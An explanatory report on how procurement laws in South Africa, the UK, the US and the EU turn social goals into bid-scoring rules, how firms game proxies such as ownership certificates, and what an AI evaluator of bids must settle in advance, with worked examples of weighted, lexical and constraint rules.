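# Encoding Legally Required Social Goals in AI Evaluators and Other Optimising Systems

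## What must a public buyer weigh besides price, and how can that be gamed?

Public procurement is the purchase of goods, services and building works by public bodies, such as laptops for a ministry, a school for a town or dressings for a hospital. According to OECD figures, it came to 12.7% of GDP in 2023 across the organisation's member countries, most of them rich, and to 29.9% of their government spending. Officials who spend this money have to get good value and treat suppliers fairly. In many countries they must also use it to create work for groups such as small firms, firms with disadvantaged owners, or local trainees. A secondary objective is a goal of this kind, which the law requires a buyer to pursue besides price and quality. A preference programme is a legal scheme that favours the bidders or bids that serve such a goal.

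Buyers can compare bids directly on price, but they can't tell from a bid how much the contract will help a disadvantaged group. They therefore measure a proxy, usually a certificate or a written promise, which a firm can provide without helping the group. Human evaluators have long faced this problem. Public bodies are now also adopting AI tools, and whoever sets one up to score bids has to state the social goal in a form that a machine can score.

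### How a tender runs

*Socioeconomic Policies in Public Procurement* (Mendoza Lopez and Hersch, 2022) divides a purchase into seven phases. In the first four, before any firm bids in the tender (the competition for the contract), officials establish the need, write the specification, study the market and set a budget, and choose a procedure. The last three are bid selection, contract management and feedback.

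Public buyers usually hold an open competition by sealed bid. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafted a model law for such competitions, and more than thirty countries based their procurement law on the 1994 version. UNCITRAL's guide to the 2011 version sets out the safeguards. The buyer sets the criteria before the competition starts and publishes them, along with how it will apply them. Firms submit their bids by a deadline, sealed so that no rival can see a price and undercut it. Officials reject late bids and open the rest in front of the bidders. They may award the contract only on the criteria they disclosed.

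An AI system might take over the scoring of bids. In the procedure that the UK's Government Commercial Agency (2022) recommends, a small panel with financial, technical and purchasing expertise marks the bids. Each evaluator first works alone, marking every bid against the published criteria and not against the other bids. A bid's criterion score is its mark on one criterion before the marks are combined. The agency recommends defining what each possible mark means. For example, a 1 should mean weak or incomplete evidence that the firm can do the job, because evaluators will interpret a label like "below par" differently. Once they finish, a moderator who took no part in the marking compares the scores with the written reasons and brings the panel to a consensus.

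The moderator also looks for comments that draw on anything outside the bid, such as an evaluator's past experience of the firm. This protects bidders from gossip and grudges, but it also means that an evaluator who has heard that a firm is a shell cannot lower its marks for that reason. That information belongs in a separate check on which firms may bid, and if that check misses the shell, the scoring will not catch it.

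Once the panel has agreed, the buyer tells winners and losers the result, with reasons, and waits through a short standstill period in which losers can ask for a review. Then the contract begins and the supplier has to perform. In their study of Swedish procurement, *SNS Economic Policy Council Report 2022*, Lundberg, Arve and colleagues (2022) observe that contracts tend to end up covering whatever costs the supplier runs up, regardless of what it bid. A social promise can drift further from the bid than the price does, because the panel scores only a written promise to hire a trainee, who starts work months later.

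### Why governments attach social goals to purchases

A government will spend the money anyway, and as a large customer it can ask suppliers to serve social goals too. The usual reasons, described in UNCITRAL's guide, are that some groups cannot compete for public contracts or take a full part in the wider economy, and that a period of favoured access may enable them to. If it works, the buyer also gains, because more firms bid next time. UNCITRAL (2026) reported in April that buyers increasingly use criteria other than price for such purposes, including training, local employment and support for small domestic firms. Poorer countries show the same trend. In the World Bank's *How to manage the economic trade-offs of public procurement policies*, Manuel García-Santana counts four new procurement policies announced by low- and middle-income countries in 2008 and 77 in 2024. His count includes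 "buy local" and "buy green" rules as well as help for small firms.

Mendoza Lopez and Hersch add that lawmakers also have a self-interested reason to attach popular goals to procurement. They can take credit if a goal succeeds. If it fails, the cost is hard to find because it is included in the price of things like roads and office furniture, and any public anger falls on the agency that bought them.

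Because that cost is hidden, the main objection is that a direct subsidy would be cleaner. Any rule that narrows competition or overrides the ranking by value tends to raise what the buyer pays. If a government wants small firms to prosper, it could give them grants or cheap credit, list the amount in the budget, and leave the procurement officer to find the best bid. Some critics of affirmative action in US federal contracting would remove every aim except efficiency from procurement. UNCITRAL does not go nearly that far, but its guide treats social goals as an exceptional measure, suited to a transition, and lists milder alternatives: technical help, simpler procedures, training in how to bid, and paying suppliers on time.

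Nobody has shown that the subsidy is cheaper. Giancarlo Spagnolo, an economist who once ran the research unit of Italy's central purchasing agency, noted in the Swedish Competition Authority's *The Cost of Different Goals of Public Procurement* (2012) that the European Union already used procurement rules to integrate its common market. No one had measured whether taxes or subsidies would have achieved that goal, or any of the others, at lower cost. "For the most part, this is a dataless debate," he wrote. Later evidence somewhat favours the critics but doesn't settle the matter. García-Santana suggests that governments could use taxes and subsidies instead, and asks for more analysis. *Buy Big or Buy Small?* (di Giovanni, García-Santana and colleagues, 2025) found, in a model built with Spanish data, that giving small firms a larger share of public contracts helped firms short of credit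 to grow, but also had unintended negative effects that were far from trivial.

Firms can also game a subsidy, because a grant for disadvantaged owners still needs a test of who qualifies, and a firm can cheat on that test. The subsidy does limit the damage, because a firm that cheats to get a grant does not thereby win the contract. Some goals, however, concern how a particular job is done, such as who gets trained on the site, and these fit most naturally in the contract. In any case, the procurement officer does not make this choice. Under UNCITRAL's model law, a tender may include a social goal only if a statute or regulation provides for it, and an officer whose statute requires a preference cannot give a grant instead.

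### How the goal enters the decision

Public buyers commonly write social goals into tenders in four ways. The first is a set-aside, a contract for which only qualifying firms may compete. Set-asides are simple to run and save other firms the expense of a bid they could not win, but they leave fewer competitors and require officials to check which firms qualify.

A price preference is a percentage adjustment that makes a qualifying firm's bid rank as if it were lower. Mendoza Lopez and Hersch give an example with a 10% preference. Firm A bids $91 without a certificate, and firm B bids $100 with one. The buyer ranks B's bid as if it were $90, so B wins. The buyer still pays B the full $100, which is $9 more than A asked.

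Preference points are points the buyer awards for a social goal, in addition to those for price or quality. A tender might offer 50 points for price, 30 for technical merit and 20 for the social goal. A bid can earn partial credit, whereas set-asides and price preferences are usually all-or-nothing. The formulas vary a good deal between statutes.

A contract condition binds the winning bidder, for instance to a wage level or a number of trainees, but doesn't affect how bids are ranked. Its effect depends on someone checking compliance during the work. Lundberg and colleagues doubt that buyers can do much of this checking for secondary objectives, because the necessary statistics are often missing and buyers may never have stated the tender's purpose clearly.

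These legal forms reflect a more general choice about how to combine two goals. A lexical rule compares bids on the first goal and uses the second only to break ties. A weighted sum multiplies each criterion score by a fixed weight and adds the results, so a strong mark on one goal can offset a weak mark on another. A constraint is a minimum that a bid must meet before the buyer optimises the remaining goal. In the Swedish Competition Authority's volume, Steven Kelman, who headed US federal procurement policy from 1993 to 1997, uses "constraint" more broadly, for duties such as avoiding nepotism. He remarks that an agency could respect every such constraint by never buying anything, which is also true of constraints in the narrower sense used here.

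### Proxies and how firms game them

All of these devices rely on a proxy, which is measured in place of the goal itself. For example, many US programmes meant to help minorities and women in business ask for proof that members of the group own at least 51% of the firm. Ownership is reasonable to ask about, but it shows only who holds the shares, and the goal was for members of these groups to run businesses, earn from them and gain experience. Proxy gaming means raising the measured value without serving the goal.

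Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. A certificate that reliably indicated real disadvantage when it had no value will do so less reliably once it helps firms win contracts.

A preference for small firms can stop serving its purpose without anyone making a false statement. UNCITRAL's guide warns that firms may choose "artificially to remain" small to keep their preference. Such a firm is correctly measured as small, but the preference was meant to help it grow and compete. With a front company, the measurement is wrong, because the company qualifies on paper while an ineligible firm controls it or takes the benefit. Inspectors can in principle expose a front, and investigators have done so in real cases. Inspection cannot solve the problem of firms that stay small, because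 they do qualify, and only a change in the rule can remove their reason to stay small.

### Three optimisers

An optimiser is anyone or anything that searches for the option that does best on some measure. A tender involving an AI system has three optimisers, each with a different measure.

The buyer chooses the rule and ideally wants both value and the social goal, but buyers are officials with interests of their own. Maréchal and Morand (2021) studied French public contracts from 2017 and found that political preferences influenced the decision to use social clauses. They also point to a possible link between social or environmental objectives and favouritism, though this is more a suspicion than a finding. For example, an official who already has a local firm in mind could pick a social criterion on which that firm would score well.

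The bidder wants the contract on profitable terms and has two advantages. It knows more than the buyer about its own costs and abilities, which Lundberg and colleagues treat as the central difficulty in procurement. It also knows the scoring rule, because the law requires the buyer to publish it. Publication keeps officials honest and helps serious firms prepare good offers, but a dishonest firm also learns exactly which criteria it must appear to meet and how much each is worth.

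The AI evaluator is an AI system that scores, ranks or recommends bids. It can be an optimiser in two senses. It may apply a rule people have given it to find the bid with the highest total. Or its developers may have trained it, adjusting it over many examples until its outputs scored well on some measure. A flaw in that measure can then carry over into the system's behaviour. There is little experience with AI evaluators, and the experts UNCITRAL consulted for its 2026 note urged caution about using AI to evaluate tenders. They suggested safeguards such as disclosure, record-keeping and audits for bias. No known experiment has tested an AI evaluator on real awards under a legal preference, so any judgement about how one would behave there is partly inferred from other settings.

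An evaluator that sees only the documents, whether human or machine, can add up the marks correctly and still rely on a false number. In an invented tender, three firms bid for the same contract, and their bids differ only in price and the social goal, which carries up to 20 points.

| Bid | Price (millions) | Social score the evaluator sees | Qualifying certificate | True social score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
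| A | 10.0 | 4 | no | 4 |
| B | 10.8 | 12 | yes | 12 |
| C | 11.5 | 20 | yes | 2 |

A is the cheapest and does little for the social goal. B costs more and does a fair amount. C is a front for an ineligible firm, but its papers are in order and earn full marks, and the evaluator has no access to the last column. On paper, moving from A to B adds eight points for 0.8 million, and moving from B to C adds another eight for 0.7 million. In fact, choosing C over B costs the public 0.7 million more and loses ten points.

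## How do laws turn a social goal into a scoring rule?

Bid A, B or C can win, depending on the buyer's scoring rule. Lawmakers and ministries write part of that rule, and the officials running the tender fill in the rest. South Africa prescribes an exact formula but lets each buyer decide what counts as the social goal, while the European Union lets buyers choose the formula but restricts what they may score.

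### Points measured from the lowest bid

South Africa's constitution requires public procurement to be fair, equitable, transparent, competitive and cost-effective. It also lets public bodies favour people whom unfair discrimination has disadvantaged. The Preferential Procurement Policy Framework Act of 2000 puts that permission into practice with preference points. A bid can earn up to 100 points in all. On contracts worth up to 50 million rand, 80 of them are for price and 20 for the social goal; on larger contracts the split is 90 and 10. Regulations issued in 2022 give the formula for the smaller contracts:

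price points = 80 × (1 − (bid − lowest bid) / lowest bid)

The lowest bid gets all 80 points. A bid 10% above the lowest gets 72, and a bid twice the lowest gets none. The same formula applies to larger contracts, with 90 points instead of 80.

The table shows the sum of price points and social points for the three bids under both splits. The 90/10 column halves the social scores to fit a ten-point scale. The last column uses the 80/20 split again and adds a fourth bid, D, which is priced at only 7.0 million and earns no social points.

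| Bid | 80/20 | 90/10 | 80/20 after D arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (10.0 million) | 80 + 4 = 84 | 90 + 2 = 92 | 45.7 + 4 = 49.7 |
| B (10.8 million) | 73.6 + 12 = 85.6 | 82.8 + 6 = 88.8 | 36.6 + 12 = 48.6 |
| C (11.5 million) | 68 + 20 = 88 | 76.5 + 10 = 86.5 | 28.6 + 20 = 48.6 |
| D (7.0 million) | – | – | 80 + 0 = 80 |

Under 80/20, the front company, C, wins. With its true social score, it would have had 70 points and come last. Under 90/10, the cheapest bid wins, even though no firm has changed its price or its promises.

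Anyone can use the formula to calculate how much a full social score is worth. Under 80/20, a bid with all 20 social points can be 25% more expensive than the lowest bid and still tie with it, if the lowest bid has no social points. Under 90/10, the price margin is about 11%.

The law fixes how many points the social goal can carry, and each public buyer picks the proxy that earns them. The 2017 regulations tied the points to a firm's official score for black economic empowerment, which covers ownership among other things. Under the 2022 regulations, as the South African news site Polity (2022) explained, a buyer may instead award them for specific goals that it names in the tender. The Act also lets a buyer pass over the top scorer if objective criteria justify it, and cancel a contract that a firm won by giving false information to obtain a preference.

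Bid D shows a weakness of measuring every price from the lowest one. When the lowest bid is 10 million, a bidder loses 8 points for each extra million. When D bids 7 million, the loss rises to 11.4 points per million, so the social goal counts for less against price. D wins easily and also changes the order of the original three bids. A moves from last to first among them, and B and C tie. This order matters if the buyer wants several suppliers, or if D withdraws after scoring and the buyer turns to the next firm on the list without rescoring. In that case A wins. But the formula counts only acceptable bids, meaning those that meet the tender's conditions, so C wins if the buyer rejects D before scoring.

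A low bid can also change which of the other bidders wins. Suppose firm E bids 10.0 million and has 12 social points, and firm F bids 10.9 million and has 20. F wins by 92.8 to 92. If firm G then bids 8.8 million with no social points, G scores 80, F falls to 80.9 and E to 81.1, so E wins. G's owners could bid this way to help E, but they would need to guess the rival prices well, which sealed bidding makes difficult. If they bid slightly lower, G would win the contract itself.

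When a buyer can't tell in advance whether the price will fall above or below 50 million rand, the tender documents list both splits, and the lowest acceptable bid determines which one applies. If the three original prices were five times as high, A would ask exactly 50 million rand, the 80/20 split would apply, and C would win. If A instead asked 50.1 million, A would win because the higher price would trigger the 90/10 split.

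### Minimum marks before price

South Africa nearly replaced this system. Parliament passed a Public Procurement Act in 2024 to consolidate 34 pieces of procurement legislation, and in April 2026 the National Treasury published draft regulations to put it into effect. *The shift in the evaluation criteria in South African public procurement* (2026), by the law firm Werksmans, describes the draft's four criteria: the bidder's capacity to deliver, the technical merit of its offer, preference and price. Under the draft, a bid had to reach 70% on each of the first three before the buyer looked at its price.

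If the buyer in the invented tender had used the social scores to mark the preference criterion, the pass mark would have been 14 out of 20. A, with 4, and B, with 12, would have failed, leaving only C, with its false 20. A high pass mark removes honest firms that do a fair amount for the goal but doesn't stop a firm that fakes a perfect score. With a pass mark of 10, B and C would have passed, and B would have won on price.

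The draft also let buyers choose the weights of the four criteria. Tucker and Nhlapo (2026), in *Draft public procurement regulations met with criticism and constitutional uncertainty*, noted that it was unclear how these flexible weights would work with the 70% minimums. For example, a buyer could have given preference a weight of only 5% and still have excluded every bid that scored below 70% on it.

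Other parts of the scheme would have restricted who could compete or what the winner had to do. Buyers would have had to set aside certain contracts below 20 million rand for firms wholly owned by members of a listed group, such as black women, young people or military veterans. On contracts of 100 million rand or more, the winner would have had to subcontract at least 25% of the contract's value to firms wholly owned by South African citizens. Under one eligibility test, a bidder would have had to show that at least 40% of its earlier purchasing had gone to firms at least 51% owned and managed by black people. Werksmans pointed out that a current certificate would no longer be enough. A spending record takes longer to acquire than a certificate, but a new firm with honest intentions would also lack one.

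None of this took effect. The Constitutional Court heard a challenge to the Act in May 2026 and struck down all of it on 17 September, before the government had brought it into force. Broughton (2026) reported in *Procurement Act struck down by Concourt* that the judges were unanimous. They objected to how Parliament had passed the Act. People at the committee meeting on the rewritten preferences chapter had four hours to read it and two minutes each to respond, and the Treasury had considered only about 40 of 112 written submissions.

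The Constitutional Court's official summary, *Case CCT 103/25 & CCT144/25* (2026), contrasts the points system with the rewritten chapter, which centred on mandatory set-asides and entry conditions. Under the chapter, the law itself would have routinely excluded whole categories of bidders. The court held that a change of this size needed fresh consultation. It did not decide whether set-asides or minimum marks are constitutional, so Parliament could try to pass similar rules again after a proper process.

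The 2022 regulations, including the 80/20 and 90/10 formulas, remain in force for now. The finance minister, Enoch Godongwana, accepted the judgment, but in SAnews' *Godongwana notes Constitutional Court judgment on Public Procurement Act* (2026) he described the current system as "fraught with challenges", including corruption, fraud and a failure to stimulate local industries.

### Minimum weights

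The United Kingdom sets a minimum weight for the social goal and lets the buyer choose the formula. The UK Government's *Procurement Policy Note 026* (2026), published in August, applies to tenders that central government bodies start on or after 1 January 2027. "Social value" must make up at least 10% of the total score on contracts worth £1 million or more, and at least 20% on those worth £5 million or more. Earlier rules already required 10%, so the change doubles the minimum for large contracts. It also narrows the goal to two outcomes, good jobs and skills, with six award criteria between them. A bidder might earn marks by paying more than the minimum wage or by offering apprenticeships to people who face barriers to employment.

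The note is government policy and has less legal force than a statute. Buyers must still obey the Procurement Act 2023, which requires award criteria to relate to the contract and be proportionate. They must not discriminate against suppliers from countries with which the UK has trade agreements, a rule that is in tension with the note's aim of "good British jobs". If no suitable criterion exists for a contract, the policy doesn't apply. If one does, the weight seems compulsory. Totis Kotsonis, a procurement lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *UK looks to government procurement to bolster local jobs and skills* (2026), called this "somewhat unsatisfactory", because 20% may be too much for some contracts. He thought buyers could arguably rely on case law to justify a lower figure, and hoped guidance would make this clearer. The government promised guidance for autumn 2026, with detailed sub-criteria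 and instructions for evaluating answers.

A minimum weight doesn't determine how much the social goal will affect the result. The UK Government's *Bid Evaluation Guidance Note* (2021), written under the previous procurement regulations, warns that price can still decide a tender if most bidders get the same quality mark, no matter how heavily quality is weighted. Similarly, if every firm hires a good bid writer and scores between 16 and 18 out of 20 for social value, a criterion with a nominal weight of 20% separates the bids by at most two points. A firm that makes modest, truthful promises may then lose marks to one that writes better.

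The 2021 guidance also advises against scoring prices relative to the lowest bid, unless there is a specific business reason and senior staff approve it. This is mainly because the method favours firms that bid very low at the expense of quality, even when quality carries more weight. One alternative is price per quality point. The buyer divides each bid's price by its quality score and picks the lowest result, so a new bid can't change any other bid's figure. The drawback, according to the guidance, is that very different bids can tie. For example, an £80 bid with 40 points and a £100 bid with 50 points both cost £2 a point.

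Under this method, the new policy note applies the 10% or 20% to the quality score alone. Suppose the invented prices are in pounds, so that the 20% minimum applies, and each firm earns 60 of the 80 points available for other aspects of quality. A then has 64 quality points and costs £156,250 a point, B has 72 and costs £150,000, and C has 80 and costs £143,750. C wins again, and adding bid D would not change these figures. If social value had counted for 10%, and the firms had done equally well on the rest, A would have won. The result is more stable because it no longer depends on the lowest bid, but the buyer still pays for C's false score.

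The policy note does more than the South African formula to check that suppliers keep their promises after winning a contract. For contracts worth £5 million or more, the buyer should set at least one performance indicator for social value, publish it, and report on it at least once a year. Poor results can count towards excluding the supplier from later tenders. This gives the supplier a reason to keep its promise, provided that the indicator measures the right thing. For example, counting work placements would not show whether anyone learned a trade.

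### Set-asides and a 10% price preference

In the United States, Congress and the regulators fix most of the rule in advance, and the buyer mainly decides whether it applies and who qualifies. Federal buyers must normally set a contract aside for small firms if the contracting officer reasonably expects at least two of them to bid at fair market prices. This "rule of two" relies on the officer's judgement of a market they may not know well. In the invented tender, a set-aside for certified firms would exclude A, and B would beat C on price. C, the front, could still have affected the outcome, because it may have been one of the two firms whose expected bids justified the set-aside.

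The price preference applies in open competitions and favours firms in the HUBZone programme, named after "historically underutilized business zones", which are areas with low incomes or high unemployment. To qualify, a small firm must have its main office in such a zone and at least 35% of its employees living in one. Under the Small Business Act, the buyer treats a HUBZone firm's price as lower than a large competitor's if it is no more than 10% higher. In practice, the buyer adds 10% to the large competitor's price before comparing them.

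If B and C hold HUBZone certificates and A is a large firm, the buyer treats A's price as 11.0 million. B then has the lowest price, at 10.8 million against C's 11.5 million, so B wins and the buyer pays B 10.8 million. If A were a small firm without the certificate, the buyer would not raise its price, and A would win.

The result depends slightly on whether the rule marks up uncertified bids or discounts certified ones. Taking 10% off the certified firms' prices, as in the example from Mendoza Lopez and Hersch, gives B 9.72 million and C 10.35 million, so B still beats A's 10.0 million. But a certified bid of 11.05 million would beat A under the discount, which lowers it to 9.945 million, and lose under the markup, which raises A's bid to only 11.0 million. Anyone who writes a "10% price preference" into software therefore has to know which method the statute means.

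C loses here because its price was too high. Its certificate counts as much as B's, and C would have won with any price below 10.8 million. A price preference does limit the financial damage from a front company, because the buyer never pays more than 10% above the best large competitor's price. Under South Africa's 80/20 split, the corresponding limit can reach 25%.

Recent American changes have affected who is eligible more than the percentages. Since January 2025 a firm bidding for a HUBZone contract has generally had to meet the conditions on the day of its offer, and it renews its certificate every three years instead of every year. In October 2025 the Department of Transportation changed its programme for disadvantaged firms, which covers roads, transit and airports that states and cities build with federal money. The department no longer presumes that women and members of certain racial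 groups are disadvantaged, so each owner has to show disadvantage individually. Officials used to check membership of a group, but they must now assess a personal account, which is harder to reduce to a yes or no.

In April 2025 the president ordered officials to cut the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal buyers, back to what statutes require or what is otherwise essential. Agencies began using replacement text that year through temporary deviations, ahead of formal rulemaking. The HUBZone preference is in a statute, so only Congress can repeal it.

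### Criteria linked to the contract

European Union law mainly regulates what a buyer may score. Under the 2014 directive on public procurement, award criteria can include social aspects, but they must be linked to the subject matter of the contract. A buyer could score a bidder's plan to train apprentices on the building site that the contract pays for, but not the firm's general policy on social responsibility, because that concerns the company as a whole. For the same reason, a certificate showing who owns the bidder would be hard to justify as an award criterion. The directive does let buyers reserve some contracts for sheltered workshops and for businesses whose main aim is to employ disabled or disadvantaged people, if such workers make up at least 30% of the staff.

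The link requirement pushes buyers to score promises about the work rather than facts about the bidder. A front company with the right shareholders gains little from such a rule, but a firm that makes a promise it doesn't intend to keep may gain more. The directive partly addresses this risk by requiring buyers to set criteria that let them verify what bidders tell them and, in case of doubt, to check that the information and proof are accurate.

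Buyers must also publish the relative weight of each criterion, though they may give a range, or an order of importance if weights are not possible for objective reasons. The directive sets no minimum weight for social criteria and no standard price formula. In a 2016 case about a Belgian survey contract, decided under the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a buyer need not publish its detailed method for marking and ranking bids, as long as the method does not alter the published criteria or weights. Under the British guidance of 2021, buyers were to disclose the whole methodology.

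The choice of formula can matter as much as the weights. A common alternative to South Africa's formula multiplies the points for price by the lowest bid divided by the firm's own bid. With 80 points for price and 20 for the social goal, A gets 84, B 86.1 and C 89.6, the same order as before. When D bids 7 million, A's lead over C on price shrinks from 10.4 points to 7.3, whereas under the South African formula it grows from 12 to 17.1. C therefore stays ahead of A under the alternative formula, so two buyers who publish the same weights and receive the same four bids could rank A and C in opposite orders.

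### What the buyer still has to decide

South Africa's law prescribes the exact arithmetic, but even it leaves open what earns the social points and when an objective reason justifies passing over the top scorer. A British buyer has to decide whether a promise of apprenticeships deserves 12 marks or 16, and an American contracting officer has to predict who will bid. Much of this judgement takes place before any scoring, and it can change the winner even when the arithmetic is correct.

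Officials have been able to settle some of these matters as they arose. Whoever sets up an AI evaluator has to settle many of them in advance, including small ones that a human panel might never notice. For example, the South African formula gives negative price points to any bid more than twice the lowest, and a program has to either keep the negative number or replace it with zero. The instructions also have to specify whether to remove unacceptable bids before finding the lowest price. If they don't cover these points, the system will still produce a ranking, and the officials may not realise that it depends on how the program happens to handle them.

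The UK Government recommends testing a scoring method on invented bids, including very low ones, before publishing it. This would reveal the effect of bid D. A buyer could also include an invented bid from a front company with perfect paperwork and no social benefit, and raise its price until it stops winning. Against A and B under the 80/20 formula, C would keep winning at any price below 11.8 million. The buyer would then know, before any real firm had bid, that the rule could make it pay 1.8 million more than the cheapest offer for a social benefit that did not exist.

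## Should the goal be a priority, a weight or a constraint?

Bid B lost under both South African splits and under the British price per quality point. Because of the mathematical form of those rules, B could not have won at any weight.

### The rules in formal terms

One bid dominates another if it is at least as good on both goals and better on at least one. A bid is Pareto-optimal if no other bid dominates it. On the scores available to the evaluator, A, B and C are all Pareto-optimal, since a buyer who switches from one to another gains on one goal and loses on the other. A bid of 11.0 million with 10 social points would not be Pareto-optimal, because B is cheaper and has more social points.

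Few people would object to discarding dominated bids, but that still leaves three candidates for one contract. Ceyhan (2026), in *ParetoChat*, sets out the usual methods for choosing among Pareto-optimal options. They include the three rules introduced earlier, which look like this if p is a bid's price in millions and s its social score:

- **Lexical rule:** take the bid with the lowest p, and use the highest s to break ties. A law could also reverse the order and put the social goal first.
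- **Weighted sum:** take the bid with the highest value of s − k × p. The number k is how many social points the buyer would give up to save a million.
- **Constraint:** among the bids with s of at least m, take the one with the lowest p. The number m is the legal minimum.

A constraint alone can't separate two bids that pass at the same price, even if one has 12 points and the other has 18. Ceyhan's version fixes this by giving the points a tiny weight, just enough to favour the bid with 18.

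### Why no weight selects B

Going from A to B adds 8 points for 0.8 million, or 10 points per million, so B beats A only if k is at most 10. Going from B to C adds another 8 points for 0.7 million, or about 11.4 points per million, so B beats C only if k is at least 11.4. No value of k meets both conditions.

With a lowest bid of 10 million, South Africa's 80/20 split gives k = 8, and C wins. The 90/10 split gives k = 18 on the same 20-point scale, and A wins. If Parliament moved the split gradually from 80/20 to 90/10, the contract would pass directly from C to A between 84/16 and 85/15.

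On a graph of price against social score, a straight line from A to C reaches 12 points at 10.75 million. B charges 10.8 million for those 12 points, so it lies slightly on the expensive side of the line, and a weighted sum never picks a bid from that side. Ceyhan calls such an option "unsupported". If B had asked 10.7 million, less than 1% lower, it would have won for any k between 10 and 11.4. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) shows that if the Pareto-optimal options form a curve that bulges towards better values, practically every one of them wins under some set of weights. If the curve bends the other way, only the two ends can win. Three bids in a tender may not form the first kind of curve.

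Dividing price by quality doesn't let B win either, because the bid with the lowest price per quality point is always one that some weighted sum would also choose. A constraint does let B win, as it did with a pass mark of 10. Any minimum above 4 and up to 12 gives the same result.

These results use the scores on paper. With its true score of 2, C is worse than both A and B on both goals, so it drops out and B wins at any k below 10, including South Africa's 8. The false certificate is the only reason that no weight selects B on the paper scores.

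### Strict priority and the tolerance band

A lexical rule can't select B either. It picks A if price comes first and C if the social goal does. Under a price-first rule, a bid of 10,000,000 with 4 social points beats a bid of 10,000,001 with 20. Manzini and Mariotti (2012) argue in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders* that hardly any house buyer, even one who cares most about price, would turn down a much better neighbourhood to save a few dollars.

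Strict priority also differs mathematically from a very large weight. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that no single real-valued score can represent a lexical rule if both goals vary continuously. Suppose such a score existed for a rule that puts price first. At a price of 10 million, a bid with 20 social points would have to score higher than a bid with 4, which leaves a gap between the two scores. Every other price would have its own gap, and the gaps could not overlap, because the worst bid at one price must still outrank the best bid at any higher price. Each gap would therefore contain a different fraction. But a continuous scale has more prices than there are fractions, so no such score can exist.

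Real tenders have prices in whole cents and marks in whole points, so a formula can give price strict priority. If a program subtracted 21 points for every cent of price, no social score out of 20 could make up for a single cent. That is 2.1 billion points per million, compared with 8 under the 80/20 split. A programmer who enters a large weight that is still too small may bring trade-offs back without noticing.

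An AI system can make the same substitution when it turns words into numbers. Ceyhan built a system in which a language model translates a user's requests into settings for an optimiser, and tested it on past courier assignments at the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway. In one session, the user asked it to minimise delivery delay and then asked for the lowest possible delay. The model gave delay a weight of 0.8, and later 0.9, and used a lexical rule only when the user requested one by name. The delay was 285 minutes with both the 0.9 weight and the lexical rule, so little was lost. The system also displayed its weights, so the user could see the mistake. This was only one session about couriers, but an official who tells a similar tool to "put local jobs first" would have good reason to check whether it made local jobs a strict priority or just gave them a large weight.

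A tolerance band softens a lexical rule by treating small differences on the first goal as ties. With a band of 10% above the lowest price, A and B count as equally cheap, C is too expensive, and B wins on its social score. The band effectively turns price into a constraint, because the buyer chooses the bid with the highest social score among those that cost at most 11.0 million.

Evaluators have to apply the band to all the bids together. Suppose they compare bids in pairs instead, with a band of 1 million. A and B are tied on price, and B wins on social score. B and C are also tied on price, and C wins on social score. But A is 1.5 million cheaper than C, so A beats C. The results form a cycle, and an evaluator who keeps the winner of each comparison ends up with whichever bid is compared last. The psychologist Amos Tversky proposed this kind of rule in 1969 as a description of how people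 choose, and was interested in it because it produces such cycles. Manzini and Mariotti avoid them by measuring from the best bid still in contention and removing every bid that falls short of it by more than the band.

Choosing the band's width is a separate problem. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) defends lexical rules because users can often say which goal comes first but could hardly justify weights of 0.8 and 0.2 over 0.67 and 0.33. It concedes that somebody still has to choose the tolerance. *Lexicographic Optimization* (2024) describes cases in which any tolerance above zero, however small, can move the result far from the result under a strict ordering. In the invented tender, widening the band from 7.9% to 8% changes the selection from A, with 4 social points, to B, with 12.

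### A yearly target and its shadow price

Some laws set the goal for a whole year's purchases. The US Small Business Act, as Athey, Coey and Levin quote it, sets a government-wide goal of awarding small firms at least 23% of the value of prime contracts. A buyer with such a target has to decide which contracts should count towards it.

Suppose a buyer awards ten contracts in a year. On each one, a non-qualifying firm bids 10 million and the best qualifying firm bids more. The difference, or premium, is 0.1 million on the first contract and rises by 0.2 million with each contract, reaching 1.9 million on the tenth. If the law requires two awards to qualifying firms, the cheapest way to comply is to choose them on the first two contracts, for a total premium of 0.4 million.

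The buyer can reach this result without comparing the contracts with each other, by means of a Lagrangian, a formula named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange that replaces the target with a reward for approaching it:

L = total premiums − λ × (number of qualifying awards − 2)

Here λ (lambda) is a notional reward, in millions, for each award to a qualifying firm. An award to such a firm changes L by its premium minus λ, so the buyer minimises L by choosing the qualifying firm whenever the premium is below λ. At λ = 0.4, the buyer does so on only the first two contracts. No other plan that meets the target is cheaper, because any other pair of awards has a larger total premium and further awards add to the cost. Some AI training methods use the same technique. *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* describes it as particularly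 well suited to independent activities and "fail-safe", meaning that it may not find a solution, but any solution it does find is a true one.

The shadow price is the extra cost of raising a constraint by one unit. In a smooth problem it is a single number, which *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization* describes as the rate at which the best achievable result changes as the constraint moves. Contracts come in whole units, so here it is a range. Going from two awards to three would cost 0.5 million and going down to one would save 0.3 million, so any λ between those figures gives the same awards as the target. The ineligible firm asks 10 million, so adding a uniform price preference of between 3% and 5% to its price also gives those awards.

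| Target (awards) | Total premium (millions) | Cost of one more award (millions) | Price preference that gives the same awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1% to 3% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3% to 5% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 9% to 11% |
| 10 | 10.0 | – | above 19% |

Requiring that all ten contracts go to qualifying firms, instead of two, would raise the cost from 0.4 million to 10 million. Five times as many awards cost 25 times as much because each additional award comes from a contract where qualifying firms are less competitive. If the buyer set two contracts aside at random, before seeing any bids, it would pay 2.0 million on average instead of 0.4 million.

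Pai and Vohra (2012), in *Auction Design with Fairness Concerns*, prove a general version of this result. They model an auction in which a favoured group must win with at least a certain probability. The most efficient way to ensure this is always to give every member of the group the same flat subsidy, never to use a set-aside. The subsidy is the λ of their constraint. Athey and colleagues similarly estimated that, in US timber sales, a 7.5% bid subsidy could have replaced set-asides without reducing the volume sold to small firms.

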